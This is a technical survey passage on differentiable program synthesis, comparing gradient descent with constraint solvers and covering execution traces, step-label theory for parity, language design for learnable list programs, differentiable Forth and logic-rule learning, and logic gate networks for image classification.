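| Assembly: decrement | 10²⁰ | – | – | – | – | 69.4 |
| Assembly: linked list | 10²⁹ | – | – | – | – | 16.8 |

Only Sketch solved all twelve tasks. ILP and the SMT solver each solved eight, and gradient descent solved six. Gradient descent solved the decrement task on the block machine, where ILP and the SMT solver both ran out of time, but only in about one run out of 2,400. Sketch does extra processing first, which made it slower than the SMT solver on most of the small tasks. Gaunt and colleagues credit the same processing for its success on the large ones.

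The circuits are the most surprising failures. A full adder takes two bits and a carry, and outputs their sum and the new carry. It needs five gates, and the eight examples cover every possible input, so they fully specify the task. The SMT solver found a circuit in 1.9 seconds. None of the 2,400 gradient descent runs did, although each took at least 35 times as long. Some runs hadn't converged, so Gaunt and colleagues repeated the search with five times as many training steps. Three of the 2,400 runs then found a full adder, and one found the controlled shift.

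The comparison favors constraint solvers in some ways. Every value comes from a small finite set, the examples contain no errors, and nothing has to be learned from images or other raw data. But finding a program that fits a few clean examples is the basic problem of programming by example, and gradient descent did worst at it despite getting far more attempts. None of the four methods, including the solvers, could find a program in the assembly language that merges two sorted lists, a task with about 10¹⁰³ possible programs, even in 40 hours.

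### Noise, restarts and spare parts

The tuned runs used several heuristics together. Gradient noise adds small random numbers to each step, which can move a run out of a shallow local minimum. Gradient clipping limits the length of a step. An entropy bonus rewards the learner for keeping its weights spread over several options, so it doesn't settle on one too early. *Neural Programmer*, the 2015 system that learned to answer questions about tables, also depended on noise, which "greatly improved" training, according to the paper.

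Gaunt and colleagues tested these heuristics only together, so their individual effects are unknown. The combined effect depended heavily on the settings. On the 8-bit Parity Chain, the best setting raised success from 53% to 100%, but the average setting lowered it to 42%. On the array-access task for the block machine, the best setting succeeded in 50% of runs and the average setting in 1.1%. Someone with a new task doesn't know the best setting in advance and has to search for it.

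Random restarts are the simplest remedy, because a loss of zero shows that a run has found a program that fits the examples. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the first success takes 1/p runs on average. At the untuned success rate of 14% on the 16-bit chain, that average is about seven runs, and at least one of 20 runs succeeds 95% of the time. The full adder succeeded in three of 2,400 runs, which implies an average of 800 long runs per success. At the reported speeds, 800 runs take about three days, while the SMT solver finds the same circuit in two seconds.

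A less obvious remedy is to give the learner more parts than it needs. Gaunt and colleagues tried this on a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The smallest solution in their circuit language uses two gates and two wires. With only those parts, the problem has 14 adjustable quantities and one best solution, which plain gradient descent found from 36 of 100 random starts. With a third gate and a third wire, there were 30 adjustable quantities and several solutions, and the success rate rose to 60%.

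Part of the explanation is that there are more solutions to find. The other part is that a local optimum has to be a low point of the loss in every direction at once, so each extra direction is another possible way out. A saddle is a low point in some directions and a high point in others, so training slows down there but can still escape. In the larger NAND problem, runs often stalled for a while and then continued, as they would near saddles. Gaunt and colleagues infer the saddles from these learning curves but don't prove that they exist.

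Adding gates and wires beyond the minimum also raised the success rate on the full adder. The expected time to a solution, which is the time per run divided by the success rate, showed no clear increase. Sketch took longer as the circuit grew. A solver must choose a definite value for every gate and connection and check the result on every example, so each extra part adds unknowns, constraints and combinations to rule out. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores together, so a spare gate makes each run only somewhat longer. Being able to add spare gates is useful when nobody knows how large the program has to be, and software can remove the unused ones afterwards.

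Redundancy may also explain why the Neural Random-Access Machine solved some problems that TERPRET's gradient descent could not. The machine executes all of its operations at every step, and Gaunt and colleagues speculate that this lets it develop several partial solutions at the same time.

### Training on execution traces

Labels on intermediate states address the problem directly. If the learner in the Parity Chain were also given a label of 0 for each hidden bit, the loss would gain a term −ln(1 − q_j) for each one. A force of 0.5 towards 0 would then act on a bit at 0.5 between a 0 and a 1, and the islands would disappear.

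Labels also let the learner search for each line separately. The simple machine described earlier had 640 possible lines, so there are about 10²⁸ possible ten-line programs. If a trace shows the registers before and after every line, the learner needs at most 10 × 640 = 6,400 checks. Several lines may still fit the same labels, but each extra line in the program adds 640 candidates to check instead of multiplying the total by 640.

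The Neural Programmer-Interpreter of Reed and de Freitas is the standard example of training on full traces. At each step, a network takes as input the current procedure, its arguments and the values under a few pointers. It predicts which procedure to call next, with which arguments, and whether to return to the caller. The trace contains the correct output for all three predictions, so every step has its own loss.

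For sorting, the traces came from bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The trace-trained network sorted lists of 20 digits almost perfectly after eight traces, while an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network, trained on inputs and outputs, needed more than 250 examples. After training on lists of up to 20 items, the trace-trained network sorted lists of up to 60, while the ordinary network failed beyond 25. On longer lists, the trace-trained network moved its pointers the wrong number of steps, so it seems to have had trouble counting. For addition, it trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits.

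Besides the labels, part of this advantage comes from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter's subroutines and pointers, which let it work on one column of digits at a time. Reed and de Freitas gave the ordinary network some of the same help by feeding it the digits in reverse order and having it output each digit of the sum immediately. With twice as many examples, it then generalised to numbers of just over 2,000 digits without any traces.

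Writing a full trace requires knowing the algorithm in detail, so a learner that depends on full traces can't discover an unknown program. Li and colleagues reduced this dependence with their Neural Program Lattices. For each length from one to ten digits, they supplied one addition with a full trace and 15 with only the list of elementary operations. The trained model was about as accurate on long numbers as a Neural Programmer-Interpreter trained on 16 full traces per length. A Neural Programmer-Interpreter trained on only one full trace per length couldn't add numbers longer than those in training.

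The method considers every pattern of procedure calls that could have produced a given list of operations. There are exponentially many patterns, so it groups them by how deeply the calls are nested and how many operations they have completed, and keeps one averaged state per group. The 15 partly labelled additions still include every pointer movement and written digit, so the experiment doesn't show that a single trace would make learning succeed if the other examples contained only inputs and outputs.

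Tests can replace execution traces. AlphaNPI, the system in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019), receives a library of procedures to learn and a test for each that checks whether it has finished correctly. It searches for sequences of calls that pass these tests, and it matched the fully supervised Neural Programmer-Interpreter in the paper's experiments. Somebody still has to divide the task into procedures and write the tests, which is a good part of the work of programming.

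### Searching for the hidden trace

A learner that isn't given a trace of the intermediate steps can try to reconstruct one. Chen, Liu and Song (2017), in *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, did this for parsers, which turn program text into a tree that shows its structure. The training pairs contain only the text and the finished tree. A neural network has to operate a parsing machine with five instructions, such as reading the next symbol or joining several pieces into a subtree. The machine is discrete, so no gradient passes through it.

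Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty with a toy language of sums and products. An input of three symbols, such as x + y, has 1,572 valid traces of the right length. An input of five symbols has about 2.8 million, and one of seven has about 7.5 billion. Their 24 training examples together allow about 10¹⁶² combinations of traces. Searching one example at a time reduces this to about 6 × 10¹⁰, because the counts for each example are then added rather than multiplied. Ignoring the instructions' arguments reduces the search further, leaving 23,816 candidates for a seven-symbol input instead of 7.5 billion.

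Training has two phases. The first uses reinforcement learning to find traces that produce the right tree for a single example, usually three to five of them. Many of these traces work by accident, and no single program would produce them all. The second phase therefore picks one trace per example and trains a network on that selection. If the network still fails on an example, the trace picked for it becomes less likely to be picked again. This phase found a consistent selection within 30 attempts.

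For two small programming languages, the resulting parsers made no errors on test inputs of about 5,000 symbols, up to 500 times longer than those in training. The networks that mapped text directly to trees got none of the longer inputs right. However, Chen and colleagues had to design the machine so that it could run only parsers, and they had to order the 100 to 150 training examples from short to long. Without that ordering, the method never produced a parser that worked on longer inputs.

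### Why step labels can make the difference

These experiments do not show whether better training methods could make step labels unnecessary. Theorists have studied this question on a harder problem related to the Parity Chain. Each input has d random bits, and the output is the parity of a hidden subset of them, meaning whether the subset has an odd or even number of 1s. The learner has to find the subset.

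Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the parities of any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. Take a network at any fixed setting of its weights, and compare the gradients it would receive for each possible subset. The theorem limits how much they vary:

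variance ≤ G² / 2^d,

where G measures how strongly the network's output reacts to its weights. For 30 bits the denominator is about a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whatever the answer is. The limit applies to any architecture. In the accompanying experiment, a network with one hidden layer did no better than guessing at around 30 bits.

This failure differs from the one in the Parity Chain, where the slopes are informative but can lead gradient descent to get stuck. Here there is hardly any slope to follow from any starting point, so restarts don't help. Gradient descent fails even when there are enough examples to identify the right subset. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 40 examples almost always single out one of the billion. Solving a set of linear equations then finds it quickly.

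Later work clarified the limits of this result. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an uninformative average gradient doesn't prove that training must fail, since a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the subset from gradients on individual inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had attributed the difficulty to the random choice of subset. But in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small perturbations, learn nothing meaningful about any particular subset above a certain size, such as the set of all the bits.

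*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) shows that step labels make the parity of a hidden subset of bits easier to learn. Suppose the subset has 16 of 32 input bits, so there are about 600 million possible subsets. The labels give the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then of each group of four, then of each group of eight, and finally of all 16. Each of these 15 labels depends on two earlier values. For the first label, there are only 496 possible pairs of input bits.

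Wies and colleagues proved that with step labels, a simple recurrent network learns the task in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. During training, the network sees the correct labels for earlier steps, but afterwards it has to rely on its own predictions, so mistakes could accumulate. They proved that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. If each of the 15 steps is wrong 1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 15% of the time.

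The result extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient method to learn from inputs and outputs alone, whether or not it uses gradients. However, the theorem assumes that a teacher supplies the step labels. To label the pairs in the parity task, the teacher has to know the hidden subset, which is what the learner is trying to find.

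A small image experiment shows the same gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on sets of k pictures, each containing a line that slopes up or down, to compute the parity of the number of upward slopes. With labels for the individual pictures, 2,500 training steps were enough. With only the final parity as a label, the network learned the task for one or two pictures but made no progress with three or more, even after 20,000 steps.

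Training on the final answer can also succeed where training in stages fails. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a network whose individual layers are too simple to represent a parity of more than two bits. If each layer trains separately, its gradient is exactly zero. Training all the layers together on the final output works because the later layers give the earlier ones a useful signal. So dividing a network into separately trained parts doesn't help by itself, and the benefit in the parity task comes from the information in the step labels.

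Theorists have recently studied how many examples a learner needs with and without step labels. Joshi and colleagues introduced the usual framework in 2025, and *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) builds on it. In this framework, a fixed rule repeatedly reads a sequence and adds one symbol to it, and the last symbol is the answer. Under end-to-end supervision the learner sees only the starting sequence and the answer, and under chain-of-thought supervision it sees every symbol. A central question in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) is whether a long chain is harder to learn than a single symbol when the learner sees every step.

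*CoT Information* (2025) studies a related model that separates errors in the steps from errors in the answer. The learner trains on labels for both, but only the answer counts in the test. So the learner can use the step labels to find a good program even if its own steps end up different from the labeled ones.

### Algorithms learned without step labels

Researchers can test the effect of step labels in neural algorithmic reasoning, the study of networks that imitate classic algorithms such as sorting and shortest-path search. The field's main benchmark, CLRS, covers 30 algorithms and includes labels for their intermediate steps, called hints. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the list and the two positions to compare next.

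The hints helped less than the theory might suggest. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reports that using them mostly lowered accuracy on test data unlike the training data. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, then removed the hints but kept the part of the network that normally predicts them and feeds the predictions back in, so that that part could carry any useful information. Their network, trained on inputs of up to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64, outscored one trained with hints in the standard way on 14 of 18 tasks.

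One explanation is that hints, the labels on intermediate steps, force a network to follow an algorithm that doesn't suit it. Insertion sort moves one item at a time because an ordinary processor works that way, while the network updates all the items at once. The network settled nearly all of its answers in the first few steps when it was trained without hints. With hints, its intermediate predictions often disagreed with its final output, as if the two were unrelated tasks.

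Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also used some knowledge about the steps without labelling them. Any comparison-based sorting method takes the same steps on the lists 3, 1, 2 and 30, 10, 20, so they rewarded the network for having similar internal states on such pairs. This raised the sorting score from 90.7% to 98.7%. However, the score counts each item separately. If the errors were independent, fewer than half of the 64-item lists would be completely right, far short of a correct sorting program.

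Hint-ReLIC, a 2023 method that uses hints more selectively, trains the network to ignore parts of the input that don't affect the current step. It still scored higher than the network without hints on nine of the eleven graph tasks for which both have results. On the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points, it scored 72%, compared with 42% for the network without hints.

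These results are compatible with the theory, which implies only that some tasks are out of reach without step labels. In sorting, a network that puts a few items in the right place already gets a lower loss, so gradient descent can improve the network gradually. In the parity task, identifying all but one of the hidden bits still gives predictions no better than guessing.

Step labels can also be used to check what a network has learned. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) notes that a correctly sorted list doesn't show that the network performed insertion sort, since many other procedures give the same result. Comparing the network's intermediate predictions with the step labels gives evidence about which procedure it followed.

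## How the design of the language decides what can be learned

The choice of programming language can matter as much as the choice of search method. Gradient descent solved Gaunt and colleagues' array-access task far more reliably on the assembly machine than on the block machine. Feser and colleagues redesigned the language to suit gradient descent, borrowing from functional programming. In that style, programs build new values instead of overwriting old ones and leave memory management to the language.

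### How uncertainty spreads

Their programs work on linked lists. Each memory cell holds a number and the address of the next cell in the list, and an instruction called CONS fills a new cell. In their first design, a stack pointer held the address of the next free cell, and each CONS moved it up by one.

Suppose two lines of a program are still undecided. The first line stores the number 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, and the second does the same with the number 2. The stack pointer starts at 1. It ends at 3 if both lines store a number, at 2 if only one does, and at 1 if neither does. Its marginal distribution therefore assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the values 1, 2 and 3.

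The memory contents blur too. The first cell holds 1 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.25, and its default of 0 with probability 0.25. It can hold 2 because the second line writes to the first cell if the first line did nothing. A later line that reads this cell gets a mixture of both lines' results, so a wrong value there gives little information about which line should change. Feser and colleagues found that the blurring grows with program length and substantially harms learning.

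### Four ways to remove uncertainty

The first recommendation is to fix the memory allocation in advance. Each time step gets its own cell, which stays at the default value if the step stores nothing. In the example, the first cell holds 1 or 0 and the second holds 2 or 0. A cell's contents may still be uncertain, but there is never any doubt about which line filled it. This wastes some cells but saves memory overall, because the interpreter no longer needs a separate copy of the whole memory for every step.

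The instruction pointer blurs in the same way whenever a jump is uncertain, so the second recommendation is to replace jumps with a template that has a few lines before a loop, a loop body that runs once for each list element, and a few lines after the loop. An if-then-else instruction chooses between two values instead of two places in the program, so each time step corresponds to exactly one line.

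A stronger version of this recommendation provides combinators, which are ready-made loops with a gap for the operation on each element. One combinator applies a function to every element and collects the results in a new list. Another does the same with two lists in parallel, and a third updates a running result as it goes through a list. All three also supply the position of the current element. One learned program made unexpected use of the position to find the length of a list. At each element, it sets the running result to the current position plus one instead of adding to a count. Positions start at zero, so the last value is the length.

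The third recommendation is to make registers immutable. In early versions, many random starts led to programs that overwrote their own input or an important intermediate result. With immutable registers, each line writes to its own register. This removes one blank per line and keeps every earlier value available to later lines.

The fourth recommendation concerns types. Many runs got stuck on programs that confused different kinds of data, such as by using a memory address in an addition. Feser and colleagues first added a penalty for these errors to the loss, but it made no difference. They then gave each register separate storage for integers, addresses and true-or-false values, and made each instruction read only the kind it needs. This made type errors impossible, and success rates rose on most of the simple tasks.

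### Results on list programs

For each task, Feser and colleagues drew three sets of five training examples and started 100 runs on each set, for 300 runs per model and task. A run counted as a success if its discretized program was right on all five training examples and on 25 test examples. The table shows the success rates on three simple tasks. Every model except the first uses fixed memory allocation.

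| Model | List length | Reversal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Assembly, fixed memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Assembly, fixed memory, loop template | 16% | 86% | 33% |
| Combinators | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Combinators, typed storage | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Combinators, immutable registers | 100% | 46% | 88% |
| All four recommendations | 100% | 48% | 92% |

On these three tasks, learning had some success with the loop and none with jumps. Feser and colleagues suspect that jump targets are hard to learn because a small change to one affects every value computed afterwards. Fixed memory didn't help on these tasks while the jumps remained, but it clearly helped on a task without loops, building a list of k copies of a number.

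They then tried 13 tasks, including the same three, with a larger template that had one line before the loop, three inside it and two after it. This increased the number of possible programs from about 10⁷ to about 10²⁰. The full model still almost always learned to compute a list's length, and it almost always learned to add a constant to every element. But its success rate fell to 18% on reversing a list and 38% on summing one. It added two lists element by element in 43% of runs, and succeeded in 3% or less on each of seven other tasks, such as finding the largest element.

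Feser and colleagues compared these results with λ², a 2015 synthesizer that searches systematically through programs built from combinators and uses types to rule out candidates. λ² solved ten of the 13 tasks, and it can find programs in milliseconds. The three tasks it missed were finding the last position of a given value, the element at a given position, and the second-to-last element. The full gradient-based model solved the first of these in one of its 300 runs and the second in three, so enough random restarts can sometimes solve a task even when the success rate is low.

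Restricting the language can also exclude useful programs, as the task of finding the second-to-last element shows. The assembly model with a loop template found a solution in 23% of runs, and the combinator model with typed storage did so in 8%. Both models can overwrite registers, which gives them a simple way to remember the previous element. The models with immutable registers never succeeded. Feser and colleagues suggest combining immutable registers with a few that can be overwritten, for temporary values.

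How much each recommendation helps also depends on the size of the template. With the small template, immutable registers raised the success rate on list length from 44% to 100%, while typed storage raised it only to 75%. With the large template, immutable registers alone left it below 1%, but typed storage alone raised it to 96%.

### Sketches with trainable gaps

Feser and colleagues used one template for all 13 tasks. A programmer who knows part of an algorithm can instead write a sketch for a single task, leaving slots to be trained. The sketches in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* are in Forth, an established language whose instructions mostly take their inputs from the top of a stack and put their results back there. Each slot is a small neural network. The programmer specifies which values the slot reads and what it can do, such as choose among certain instructions,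 reorder values or write new ones.

The sorting experiment starts from bubble sort. The programmer writes the outer loop, the repeated passes through the list and the handling of the stacks. In the Compare version, the slot reads two neighbouring numbers and chooses whether to swap them. In the Permute version, it reads the same two numbers but chooses among all six orderings of three stack entries. Training uses only unsorted and sorted sequences.

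After training on sequences of two or three digits, both versions sorted sequences of 64 digits perfectly, while an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network got about 13% of the digits right. Training on sequences of four digits made the Forth sketches much worse, with Compare getting 21% of the digits right and Permute 8%. Sorting four digits takes 120 machine states, and passing gradients back through so many steps made training unstable, even though the programmer's loop had removed the need to learn control flow.

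For addition, the programmer writes the procedure that moves from column to column. The slots receive two digits and a carry, and must produce one digit of the sum and the next carry. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, so the missing part amounts to a 200-row table. In the more structured version, one slot chooses the carry and another chooses the digit. After training on sums of single-digit numbers, this version added 32-digit numbers without error. The less structured version has one slot that writes both values directly to the stack. It got 99.5% of the digits right after the same training, and when trained on two-digit examples it also made no errors.

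The third experiment used arithmetic problems in English. In one example, a florist has 50 roses, sells 15 and picks 21 more, and the answer is how many the florist then has. A recurrent network reads the text, and its outputs control four slots in a Forth sketch. The slots choose the order of the three numbers, the first operation, whether to swap the result with the remaining number, and the second operation. This allows at most 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 different calculations.

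The Forth system correctly answered 96.0% of the problems in a standard test set. A sequence-to-sequence network that learned to write the equation scored 95.0%, and a version trained with extra generated data scored 98.5%. Both networks needed the correct equation for each training problem, while the Forth system learned from the answers alone. Large language models now solve such problems routinely, but the experiment is still a clear case of weak supervision, because the gradient from one final number trained the system both to read the text and to choose the operations.

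### Learning logical rules by gradient descent

A logic program needs no instruction pointer, because it is a set of if-then rules whose order doesn't matter. In inductive logic programming, a learner receives background facts and examples of true and false statements, and looks for rules that derive the true statements but not the false ones. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, made this search differentiable.

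In one of their examples, here with more descriptive names, the background facts are edge(a, b), edge(b, c) and edge(c, d). The task is to learn when there is a path from one point to another. The six true examples include path(a, b) and path(a, d), and the ten false ones include path(b, a). A correct program has two rules:

path(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)

path(X, Y) ← edge(X, Z), path(Z, Y)

The arrow means "if". Under the second rule, which is recursive, there is a path from X to Y if an edge leads from X to some point Z and there is a path from Z to Y.

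The user supplies a template for each rule, specifying how many extra variables, such as Z, the rule can contain and whether its conditions can refer to relations that are being learned. The software then lists every rule that fits the template. In this example, there are 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second, making 464 pairs. Each pair gets a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

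Every possible statement, such as path(a, c), has a probability of being true. Background facts start at 1 and all other statements at 0. One step of soft deduction then works as follows.

1. For each rule, the system finds all the ways to satisfy the two conditions, multiplies the values of the two conditions in each case, and keeps the largest product.
2. For each pair of rules, it takes the larger of the two results.
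3. It averages these results over all pairs, using the softmax weights.
4. It combines the average y with the statement's old value x as x + y − xy, which never lowers a value.

The system repeats this step a fixed number of times and compares the final values with the examples using cross-entropy. Suppose the correct pair of rules has weight 0.5 and the other pairs derive nothing. After one step, path(c, d) has the value 0.5. After two steps, path(b, d) has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and after three, path(a, d) has 0.125. If the weight rises to 0.9, path(a, d) reaches 0.73. Conclusions that need a long chain of deductions start with low values and rise steeply as the correct pair gains weight.

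Evans and Grefenstette tested the system on 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, families and graphs, with 200 runs per task. It found a correct program for all 20 tasks in at least some runs, and for 11 of them in every run. The hardest task was recognising multiples of 3, given only the numbers from 0 to 6 and the relation "is one more than". The system had to invent two helper relations, "two more than" and "three more than", and it succeeded in 10% of runs. The rules it found work for numbers of any size.

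The arithmetic of the soft deduction strongly affected these rates. Evans and Grefenstette replaced the product in the first step with the minimum of the two values. Both operations give the same result when every value is 0 or 1, so they define the same logic. But the minimum passes a gradient only to the smaller value, while the product passes one to both. The success rate on learning even and odd numbers together fell from 100% with the product to 44% with the minimum.

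### Wrong labels and memory

Classical systems for inductive logic programming required a program to fit every example, so one wrong label could rule out the intended program. A differentiable system minimises a loss instead, so it can leave a few examples unexplained. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six tasks by mislabelling some of the examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mean squared test error was at most 0.005 on five of the tasks. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.17. This advantage has since shrunk, because extensions of the classical systems now also tolerate some noise (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025, *GLIDR*).

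The main limitation is memory. The system stores a value for every possible statement, for every pair of rules, at every step. By Evans and Grefenstette's formulas, it stores about 276,000 numbers for the path example with four points. With 100 points and the same templates, it would store about 2.8 billion, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each, because the largest term grows with the cube of the number of points. Evans and Grefenstette therefore tested only small problems and limited relations to two arguments, which rules out statements such as "X gave Y to Z".

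They had first tried a smaller model with a separate weight for each rule, which would need 8 + 58 = 66 weights in the path example instead of 464. It got stuck in local optima on the harder tasks. Two rules for the same relation overwrote each other's conclusions when the system combined them. Weighting pairs of rules solved that problem but took much more memory.

### Saving memory in later systems

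Recent systems save memory mostly by not listing complete rules. In GLIDR, the user sets only the maximum number of variables in a rule. Each pair of variables has one blank, which can contain any known relation, in either direction, or stay empty. Four variables give six blanks, and with 20 relations, each blank has 41 options. GLIDR scores each option for each blank separately, so 6 × 41 = 246 scores cover about 4.75 billion rules. For each variable, the system keeps a weighted set of candidates and repeatedly narrows it by following the known facts. These facts take little space because most possible facts are false.

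The tradeoff is that GLIDR does not support recursion. Its rules can use "path" as a condition, but it checks that condition only against the facts it was given, so it can't apply a rule repeatedly to reach distant points. It is also slow at questions such as "to whom is this person related?", because it must test every possible answer. On a standard set of such questions, Johnson and colleagues needed about 40 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

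*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) also uses no rule templates. For each rule, every candidate condition gets three weights, one for including it, one for including its negation and one for leaving it out. With ten candidate conditions, 30 weights per rule cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. ANDRE learned correct rules for all ten classical tasks in its test. However, a separate procedure must first turn the facts into a table with one column per candidate condition. Sharifi and colleagues also say the design may struggle with deeply nested rules.

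Their results also qualify the earlier finding about products. If five conditions each have a probability of 0.8, their product is 0.33, and with more conditions it soon approaches zero. ANDRE instead uses a soft minimum, an average weighted towards the smallest values that still passes a gradient to all of them. On synthetic data with uncertain facts, replacing it with a product lowered the average accuracy from 92% to 76%. Evans and Grefenstette's rules had only two conditions each and mostly started from certain facts, so using a product was less likely to reduce accuracy.

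Two further systems drop the list of candidate rules. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) restricts only the types of relations that a rule can contain. The method in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) learns rules about images without templates, but it assumes that any third object in a rule about two objects links them in a chain, as Z links X and Y in the path example.

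Better engineering can reduce memory use as well. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a logic engine that runs on graphics processors. In a test that counted triangles in large graphs, the engine needed at most about 1 gigabyte when it avoided storing intermediate tables, and up to 45 gigabytes when it stored them. The test applied a fixed rule, so it doesn't show how much memory the engine would save when learning a rule.

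### How much is still being learned

In most of these experiments, success rises as people fix more of the program by hand. The two templates of Feser and colleagues show this fairly directly. The tasks and the language stayed the same, but the larger template left more blanks, and success on the sum fell from 92% to 38%. The comparison isn't perfect, because they also raised the largest allowed integer. The result contrasts with the circuit experiments of Gaunt and colleagues, in which spare gates made success more likely. One possible reason is that a spare gate can go unused, while an extra line inside a loop runs for every element and can spoil the running result.

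The number of blanks still overstates how much there is to learn. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) points out that different choices of rules can give equivalent programs, because some rules never apply and others only repeat what is already known. In the path example, the candidate "path(X, Y) if edge(X, Y) and path(X, Z)" adds nothing to the first rule. A learner judged by its predictions can't distinguish such programs.

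Generalisation to longer inputs is weak evidence of learning if the programmer wrote the loop. The bubble-sort sketch works at any length once its slot compares two digits correctly. Its perfect score on 64 digits shows that the network learned to compare digits, while the sorting algorithm came from the programmer. Similarly, Evans and Grefenstette describe their own system as "doomed to generalise" because its rules can't mention particular numbers or objects.

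They also respond to the complaint that a template solves much of the problem in advance, arguing that templates differ in how much they specify. Metagol, the classical system they compared against, needs the exact form of a recursive rule, while their own templates specify only that a rule can refer to a learned relation. Their system therefore did discover the recursion in the path program, though from a list of 464 pairs. They also tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, but this took a large cluster of computers, and they still regard the need for templates as their system's key weakness. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) lets the user adjust the amount of prior knowledge, from rules learned from scratch, through a choice among listed candidates, to rules given in full.

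A construct that is useful for many tasks contains less of the solution to any one of them than a construct written for that task. The combinators of Feser and colleagues are standard tools of functional programming, while the Forth sketch for addition contains all but a 200-row table of the school method. The list programs are therefore better evidence that gradient descent can find an algorithm, even though their success rates are much lower.

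But a well-designed language helps other search methods just as much. Feser and colleagues took the idea of combinators from λ², which solved most of their tasks faster and more reliably than gradient descent did. They concluded that differentiable languages are promising mainly where conventional synthesizers do poorly, such as in programs that have to interpret raw perceptual data. The word problems fit this conclusion. A conventional program could instantly list the calculations the sketch allows, of which there are at most 192, but choosing the right one requires reading English, which would be hard to program by hand.

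## Learning logic circuits from images

Image classification requires a program to interpret raw perceptual data. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) uses one of the simplest programming languages for this task, circuits of logic gates. Each training example is an image and its class, with no labels for what any gate inside the circuit should output.

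### Sixteen gates in every node

A gate with two input bits can receive four different pairs of bits, and it outputs 0 or 1 for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, as well as gates that copy one input and ignore the other. A differentiable logic gate network has layers of nodes. Each node has 16 scores, one per gate, which a softmax turns into weights.

During training, the wires carry numbers between 0 and 1 instead of bits. Each gate therefore needs a formula that works on such numbers and agrees with the ordinary gate when both inputs are 0 or 1. Four of the formulas, for inputs a and b, are:

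| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| AND | ab |
| OR | a + b − ab |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab |
| A (copies the first input) | a |

Each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, AND gives 0.48 and XOR gives 0.44. A node with weight 0.75 on AND and 0.25 on XOR outputs 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.47. If the inputs depend on each other, the formulas are wrong in the same way as the separate marginals described earlier.

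In the original design, the software randomly picks each node's two inputs from the previous layer before training, and training changes only the gate weights. Learning the connections as well, with a separate weight for every possible one, can take an impractical amount of memory. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would take over 3,400 gigabytes for a single layer of a typical medium-sized network.

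Comparing a pixel's brightness with thresholds converts it to bits. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. The MNIST digits need only one bit per pixel, or 784 bits per image. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the larger networks used 31 thresholds for each of the three colours, or 95,232 bits per photograph. The thresholds are also usually fixed before training, although *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes a 2024 variant that learns both the thresholds and the wiring.

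The last layer has many nodes for each class, for instance 100. The network predicts the class whose nodes output the most 1s. During training, the sums of each class's node values go through a softmax, and cross-entropy compares the result with the correct class.

### Accuracy on digits and photographs

The 2022 networks recognised 98.47% of MNIST digits with 384,000 gates, but only 62.14% of CIFAR-10 photographs with 5.12 million gates. Their random wiring did not take into account which pixels were next to each other. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) therefore used small trees of gates that slide across the image. Each tree takes a few nearby values as input, and the same gates are used at every position, so a tree that detects an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the image.

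The 2024 networks can also be deeper because they start with different scores. With random initial scores, each node starts as a mixture of many gates, and its output is close to 0.5 whatever its inputs are. The gradient also shrinks to 10–20% of its size at each gate, and the 2022 design had worked well only up to six layers. The 2024 networks instead start with about 90% of each node's weight on the gate that copies its first input. A new network therefore passes its inputs on almost unchanged, and training replaces the copies with other operations where they help. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 84.99% to 76.18% without this starting point.

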